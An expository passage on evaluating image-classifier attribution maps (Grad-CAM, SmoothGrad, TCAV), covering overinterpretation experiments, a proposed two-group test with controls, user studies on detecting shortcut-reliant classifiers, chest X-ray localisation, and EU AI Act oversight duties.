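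People may also miss information that a computer could extract. In Cardozo and colleagues' experiment, a second classifier could often tell which kind of network a map came from, even where people might have seen nothing. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore most plausible for someone who looks at one map of one network, with nothing to compare it to.

### A map can depend on the network and still be wrong

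Suppose someone took a perfectly faithful method and flipped every map from left to right. The flipped maps would still change whenever the network changed, so the method would pass a randomisation test even though it marked the wrong side of almost every picture. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

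Something similar may have happened in Kuturin and colleagues' tests. A version of Grad-CAM for transformers computed its maps from the detector's own gradients, yet on fully generated photographs, deleting the regions it marked changed the detector's output significantly less than deleting randomly chosen regions. The test used only blurring to delete regions, so another method might have given a different result.

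### When a human-looking map would be wrong

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the evidence that classifiers need, whether or not it made sense to people. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They masked each photograph one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024.

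| Input | Accuracy of a ResNet20 trained on full images |
|---|---|
| Full images | 92.52% |
| The 5% of pixels selected for that network | 92.48% |
| A random 5% of pixels | 9.98% |

Four people saw only 5% of the pixels from each of 100 images and, on average, classified just 19.2% of the images correctly. The selected pixels looked like scattered specks, yet the networks classified them with slightly more confidence than the full photographs.

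Inception v3 had a similar problem on ImageNet. On average, the network needed about 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were concentrated along the borders, nearly the opposite of the region a central blob would mark. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

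Carter and colleagues conclude that if a model relies only on such patterns, a faithful explanation should look nonsensical, and a method that favours human-looking maps could mislead its users. The experiment does not establish this condition, because it shows that the selected pixels are enough for the network's answer, not that the network depends on them when the rest of the photograph is present. The procedure searches a huge number of pixel subsets, so it may find unusual combinations that happen to keep the network's confidence high.

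To answer this objection, the researchers trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks reached 92.49% accuracy on selected pixels from test images, which the researchers take as proof that the pixels contain real patterns in the data. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels. Their positions could therefore reveal that prediction to the new networks, much as a bird-shaped hole can reveal a bird. The new networks were almost exactly as accurate as the original, which is what we would expect from such a leak.

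The comparison between networks avoids this problem because it involves no retraining. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, differing only in its random initialization, classified the same subsets with 25.8% accuracy. An edge map or gaze map is the same for both networks, so it can't correctly show which pixels are enough for each to classify an image.

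### A minimal test

These cases suggest a test that uses only trained networks. Random networks are easier to produce, but Binder and colleagues point out that nobody deploys them, so it is unclear what we would learn in practice from testing them. The design below uses the watermark as an example.

1. **Train two groups of networks that differ in whether they need the feature.** One group learns from data in which the watermark goes with dogs, and the other from data in which it is equally common on cats and dogs. Both groups must see the watermark in training, because Clark and colleagues' networks gave it the most importance when it was new to them. Each group needs several networks with different random starts.

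2. **Confirm the difference without using any map.** Add the watermark to photographs, remove it from others, and record how much each network's output changes. Yang and Kim made this kind of check by removing objects or scenes and measuring accuracy. If the two groups react in the same way, their maps have no difference to reveal.

3. **Make maps of the same images for every network and control.** The controls should include an edge filter and a central blob, with the same blurring, rescaling and treatment of signs as the attribution maps. Some images should contain a faint, off-centre watermark and a conspicuous object that doesn't matter. Clark and colleagues likewise call for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings.

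4. **Compare the two groups' maps on each image.** The score on the watermark should be higher for the networks that need it, by more than it varies within a group. The edge filter and the blob score exactly zero here, however good their maps look.

5. **Delete the highest-scoring regions and measure the change in each network's output.** An attribution method should beat the best control, using at least two ways of filling the gaps. On Kuturin and colleagues' earlier detector, filling with the average colour instead of a blur turned the advantage of their region-based methods into a disadvantage.

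6. **Put an interval around each advantage.** Kuturin and colleagues count a method as working only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above zero. They also resample whole scenes where they can, because their 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes. Treating every photograph as independent had made the intervals too narrow, in one case by more than a third.

Researchers need both the comparison between groups and the deletion test. A flipped map could differ between the groups, but it would usually fail the deletion test because it marks the wrong place. A map that covers the main object might do well on the deletion test, as the gaze maps did on vehicles, but it would be the same for both groups.

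Passing the test is stronger evidence than failing it. Yang and Kim note that deletion tests assume a single set of important features, and a network may have several sets that are each enough for its answer. Deleting one set then changes little, even if the map was right to mark it. Showing the network only the marked region is a useful extra check. Kuturin and colleagues add that an interval that includes zero doesn't prove a map is uninformative, since a larger sample might have revealed an advantage.

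The main drawback is having to train the extra networks. A developer who has only one network could fine-tune copies of it on data in which the suspected feature is balanced, then compare their maps with the original's. This works only for a feature the developer already suspects. The result also applies only to similar networks, as the difference between Kuturin and colleagues' two detectors shows.

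## What overseers can conclude from an attribution map

A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier usually has one network and a set of heatmaps, and someone there has to approve or reject the product or correct one of its answers. That person should give a heatmap less weight the more often a faulty network would produce one that looks just as good.

### A map that shows what the viewer expected

In their 2022 study of hidden shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. If the attribution map marks the tag, she may discover the fault. But if the map highlights the bright edges of the joint, which she would have examined herself, she is likely to conclude that the classifier uses them too. The classifier's correct answers make the problem worse because they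 give her no mistake to investigate.

A reassuring attribution map may be only weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a shortcut. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut, and the engineer sees one map from each.

| Kind of map | Looks right for sound classifiers | Looks right for classifiers with a shortcut | Shortcuts among the maps that look right |
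|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the image | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 78 (18%) |
| Usually exposes the shortcut | 64 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 66 (3%) |

Before she sees a map, the risk of a shortcut is 20%. A reassuring map that mostly follows the image lowers it only to 18%, while one that usually exposes shortcuts lowers it to 3%. In general,

odds of a shortcut after a reassuring map = odds before × P(looks right | shortcut) / P(looks right | sound)

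An edge filter's map looks right equally often in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The engineer can't work out this ratio from the map, however neatly it fits the joint. Someone has to measure it on classifiers with known faults. In Clark and colleagues' watermark study, the scores of networks with and without the shortcut overlapped heavily, so the first row is probably closer to the truth for the methods they tested.

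### What people infer from maps

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could tell from attribution maps what a network relied on. They trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, many of which had a word written on them. For one network, the word always named the object. For another, it was chosen at random. They then tested each network on photographs without words to see whether its accuracy dropped.

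Fifty online workers looked at sets of four photographs with maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. Each person did six tasks, giving 300 answers in total. Even if all of these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 58%, which leaves room for a small benefit from these maps but not a large one.

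The cab photographs suggest how salience may have misled people. Both networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. Yet people thought the caption mattered more than the picture to the network trained with correct captions, and they saw no difference between the two for the network trained with random captions. Lettering has sharp edges and high contrast, so it would stand out in any map that follows the image. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by showing people an edge map.

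The result for random captions is more certain than the one for correct captions, because a random word can't help a network. The researchers knew only that the network trained with correct captions could work without them, so it may still have used them when they were present. Consulting both kinds of map would not have helped the workers much, because whenever one kind conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

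Some of the difficulty in interpreting an attribution map comes from how people perceive it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted the object in a photograph. People accepted maps that spilled over the object's outline more readily than maps that missed part of it, which agrees with Mohseni and colleagues' cat and dog ratings. They were also more likely to accept maps with mostly very high or very low values. Their answers also depended on whether the software drew the map as a heatmap, contour lines or a solid mask. A designer can therefore make a map more convincing without changing the network or the scores.

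Zhao and colleagues also describe how a good fit could mislead someone. If the map covers the beagle in a photograph, a viewer will expect the network's answer to be "beagle", even if the answer is "grass".

### Whether people reject a faulty classifier

The user study in Adebayo and colleagues' paper is closer to the decision an overseer makes. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw a sound classifier and others saw one with a planted shortcut. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

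Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested TCAV, the method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had introduced. TCAV scores concepts instead of pixels. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and the method finds a direction v in a layer's activations that separates them from random pictures. The importance of stripes to "zebra" is then

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with ∇S · v > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

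where ∇S is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. If a small step along v raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Random pictures also yield a direction, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues typically repeat the calculation 500 times with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

These are the median ratings in the user study:

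| Explanation | No warning, sound | No warning, shortcut | Warning, sound | Warning, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps helped somewhat. People who had no warning and no explanation gave both classifiers a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median for the faulty classifier fell to 3, a statistically significant change, while the median for the sound one stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, which indicates doubt rather than rejection. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned people to reject the faulty classifier conclusively. Among people who were warned, only those given TCAV scores rejected it.

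The medians are coarse, and one is odd because people who were warned but given no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the sound one. The study also had no placebo. Presenting an edge map as an explanation would have tested whether the doubt came from what the SmoothGrad maps contained or from seeing any unfamiliar picture next to an answer.

TCAV's advantage depends on someone suspecting the shortcut and collecting examples of it beforehand. TCAV also had trouble detecting a blurred background, one of the planted shortcuts, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

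In other comparisons, attribution maps had little advantage over simpler aids. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study in which the maps helped people no more than similar training images did. Lago and colleagues describe an experiment with structured attention graphs, a more detailed kind of explanation. People took 140% longer to answer questions with these graphs, whereas ordinary heatmaps did not change their speed. When the designers made the graphs interactive, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. Explanations can therefore help people, but their designs need to be tested with users.

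### Chest X-rays

In medicine, a doctor can compare an attribution map with the visible signs of a disease. One group of researchers did this for seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, using classifiers that recognise ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide a reference, and three others drew their own outlines as a human benchmark. All seven methods located the findings significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists did.

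Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than the radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of X-rays in which its brightest point fell inside the outline, was 29% lower. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. It did worst on small findings and those with complex shapes, as we might expect from a method that enlarges a coarse grid. It beat the radiologists' overlap on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

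The classifier was excellent at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of X-rays. Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place, but the classifier may instead have relied on something other than the device, so these results don't show that Grad-CAM was unfaithful. The researchers say it is difficult to know whether the model or the attribution method causes poor localisation.

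Good localisation would leave a similar uncertainty. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect collapsed lungs. Patients already being treated often have a chest drain, and the classifier might learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. If the drain lies within the area a radiologist would outline, a Grad-CAM blob covers both and scores well. The classifier would still miss untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis.

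Some shortcuts have no particular location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner that produced the X-ray. In their own experiments, every attribution method did poorly at revealing that a network relied on a blurred background. A map of such a network still has a brightest point, which on a hip X-ray may well be on the hip even if the network relies on the scanner type.

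Mistaken explanations can also affect individual diagnoses. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers deliberately showed them incorrect computer marks. Wrong marks differ from faithful maps of a faulty classifier, but a doctor may be unable to tell them apart. If she overrules the classifier whenever the map looks strange, she will also discard some correct answers.

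### What the EU's AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to these maps. Both concern high-risk systems, a legal category with extra duties. *Article 13*, as published on the legal website RGPD, requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires the instructions for use to be complete, correct and clear.

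*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers human oversight. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available"
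- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

Neither article requires an attribution map or defines when an interpretation tool is good enough. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide from aai-institute, lists explainability techniques among the practices that help providers comply with Article 13. But a heatmap that looks right regardless of what the network relies on doesn't help anyone interpret an output correctly, and it could strengthen automation bias.

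Awareness of the risk may not be enough to counter it. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, participants given SmoothGrad maps did not reject the faulty classifier even after a warning about shortcuts. A provider that supplies heatmaps with a note about over-reliance might therefore meet the wording of Article 14 without giving overseers much real control.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed those for high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would probably come under Annex I.

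The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists the late preparation of technical standards among the problems it addresses. It also lets the Commission limit certain duties for some Annex I products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection.

The Act presumes that a system conforming to an official standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. The people writing them could still require providers who supply heatmaps to report how an edge filter and a central blob perform on the same tests as the heatmaps.

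### What would justify relying on a map

An overseer who wants to rely on a map needs estimates of how often such maps look right for sound networks and how often they look right for faulty ones, the two rates in the calculation above. Researchers can measure both on networks with planted faults, once the attribution method has beaten the model-independent controls in the previous section's test. The networks, images and faults should resemble those found in practice, because a method that reliably exposes reliance on hospital tags may miss reliance on the type of scanner.

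Attribution maps should also be tested with the people who will use them. Lago and colleagues recommend measuring usefulness by having medical professionals do the same task with and without the explanation. A third group should see a placebo, such as an edge map or the average position of the disease in other patients. The cases must include wrong answers and faulty classifiers, because with only good classifiers, anything that makes people agree with the classifier would seem useful. Researchers should score people's decisions rather than their confidence, which in the caption experiment was about the same for right and wrong answers. If doctors catch no more faults with the real maps than with the placebo, the hospital has no reason to show the maps.

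Sensible criteria for judging attribution maps can still be misapplied. Lago and colleagues' framework begins with consistency, meaning that a small change to the image, such as a lower radiation dose, should barely change the map. A map that always showed the same central blob would score perfectly. To illustrate faithfulness, they removed the region that a map had ranked highest in a synthetic mammogram. The detector's prediction stayed the same but the map changed a lot, which they take as a sign of higher faithfulness. This seems better evidence against the map, since removing the region it ranked highest had no effect on the prediction. The most charitable explanation is that the detector had other evidence that was enough by itself.

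Under the framework, users must define and justify their own pass marks for each application. This is because the same map can be good enough for choosing what to test but too weak a basis for a final decision, as the invented example from earlier shows. With the better kind of map, 34 of the 100 classifiers produce a map that looks wrong, and 18 of those rely on a shortcut. A hospital that rejected all 34 would throw out 16 sound classifiers. But if it used the maps only to choose which classifiers to investigate, it would find 18 of the 20 faulty ones by testing only 34 of the 100.

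False alarms are a realistic concern. In Adebayo and colleagues' test on hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map of the hospital tag both for networks that relied on the tag, with a similarity of 0.81, and for networks that ignored it, with a similarity of 0.61. The similarity measure has known flaws, but the results are consistent with a method that highlights conspicuous features whether or not the network uses them.

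### From a map to an experiment

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues similarly consider attribution helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient for explaining the network's internal computation. They note that a follow-up experiment, such as removing the highlighted features, can test whether those features had a causal role. Used this way, a map can still suggest something the overseer had not thought of.

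An attribution map can't mark a shortcut that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to confirm a suspected shortcut by making maps of inputs that contain it, for the class it goes with in training.

Suppose the maps of the collapsed-lung classifier are often bright around the drain. The overseer can then test the suspicion without relying on the maps:

1. Edit the drain out of X-rays of treated patients, fill the gap with plausible tissue, and record the change in the classifier's output.
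2. Add a drain to X-rays of healthy patients and count how often the answer changes to "collapsed lung".
3. Repeat both edits with an irrelevant object of similar size and contrast, such as a monitoring wire, to see whether any edit has the same effect.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy on collapsed lungs with and without a drain, using real X-rays that nobody has edited.

Covering the whole bright region would not have been enough, because that region contains both the drain and the collapse. Lapuschkin and colleagues used similar edits to test whether the horse classifier relied on the copyright tag.

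Explanations can also point to mistakes a network is already making. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores showed that a type of aneurysm, a sign of more advanced disease, was influencing the network's "mild" grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, which made the explanation more credible. The explanation also suggested a correction, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

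Some shortcuts don't show up in attribution maps, so overseers still have reason to test for them when the maps look clean. Without using a heatmap, an overseer of the hip-fracture classifier could compare its accuracy between scanner types, or check whether its answers change when the same patient is X-rayed on two machines. Overseers of language models can likewise treat a written description of a model's activations as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

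A doctor can't run such experiments during a shift, but software could run a simple one for her. Next to the map, it might report that the classifier's probability of a collapsed lung falls from 0.91 to 0.35 when the software fills the marked region with normal-looking tissue, but only to 0.88 when it fills an equally large region elsewhere. This would show that something in the marked region matters to the classifier, but not whether it is the drain or the collapse. If the probability instead fell to 0.88 for the marked region and 0.87 for the other, she would have no reason to think the classifier based its answer on the marked region, however well the map fitted the lung.
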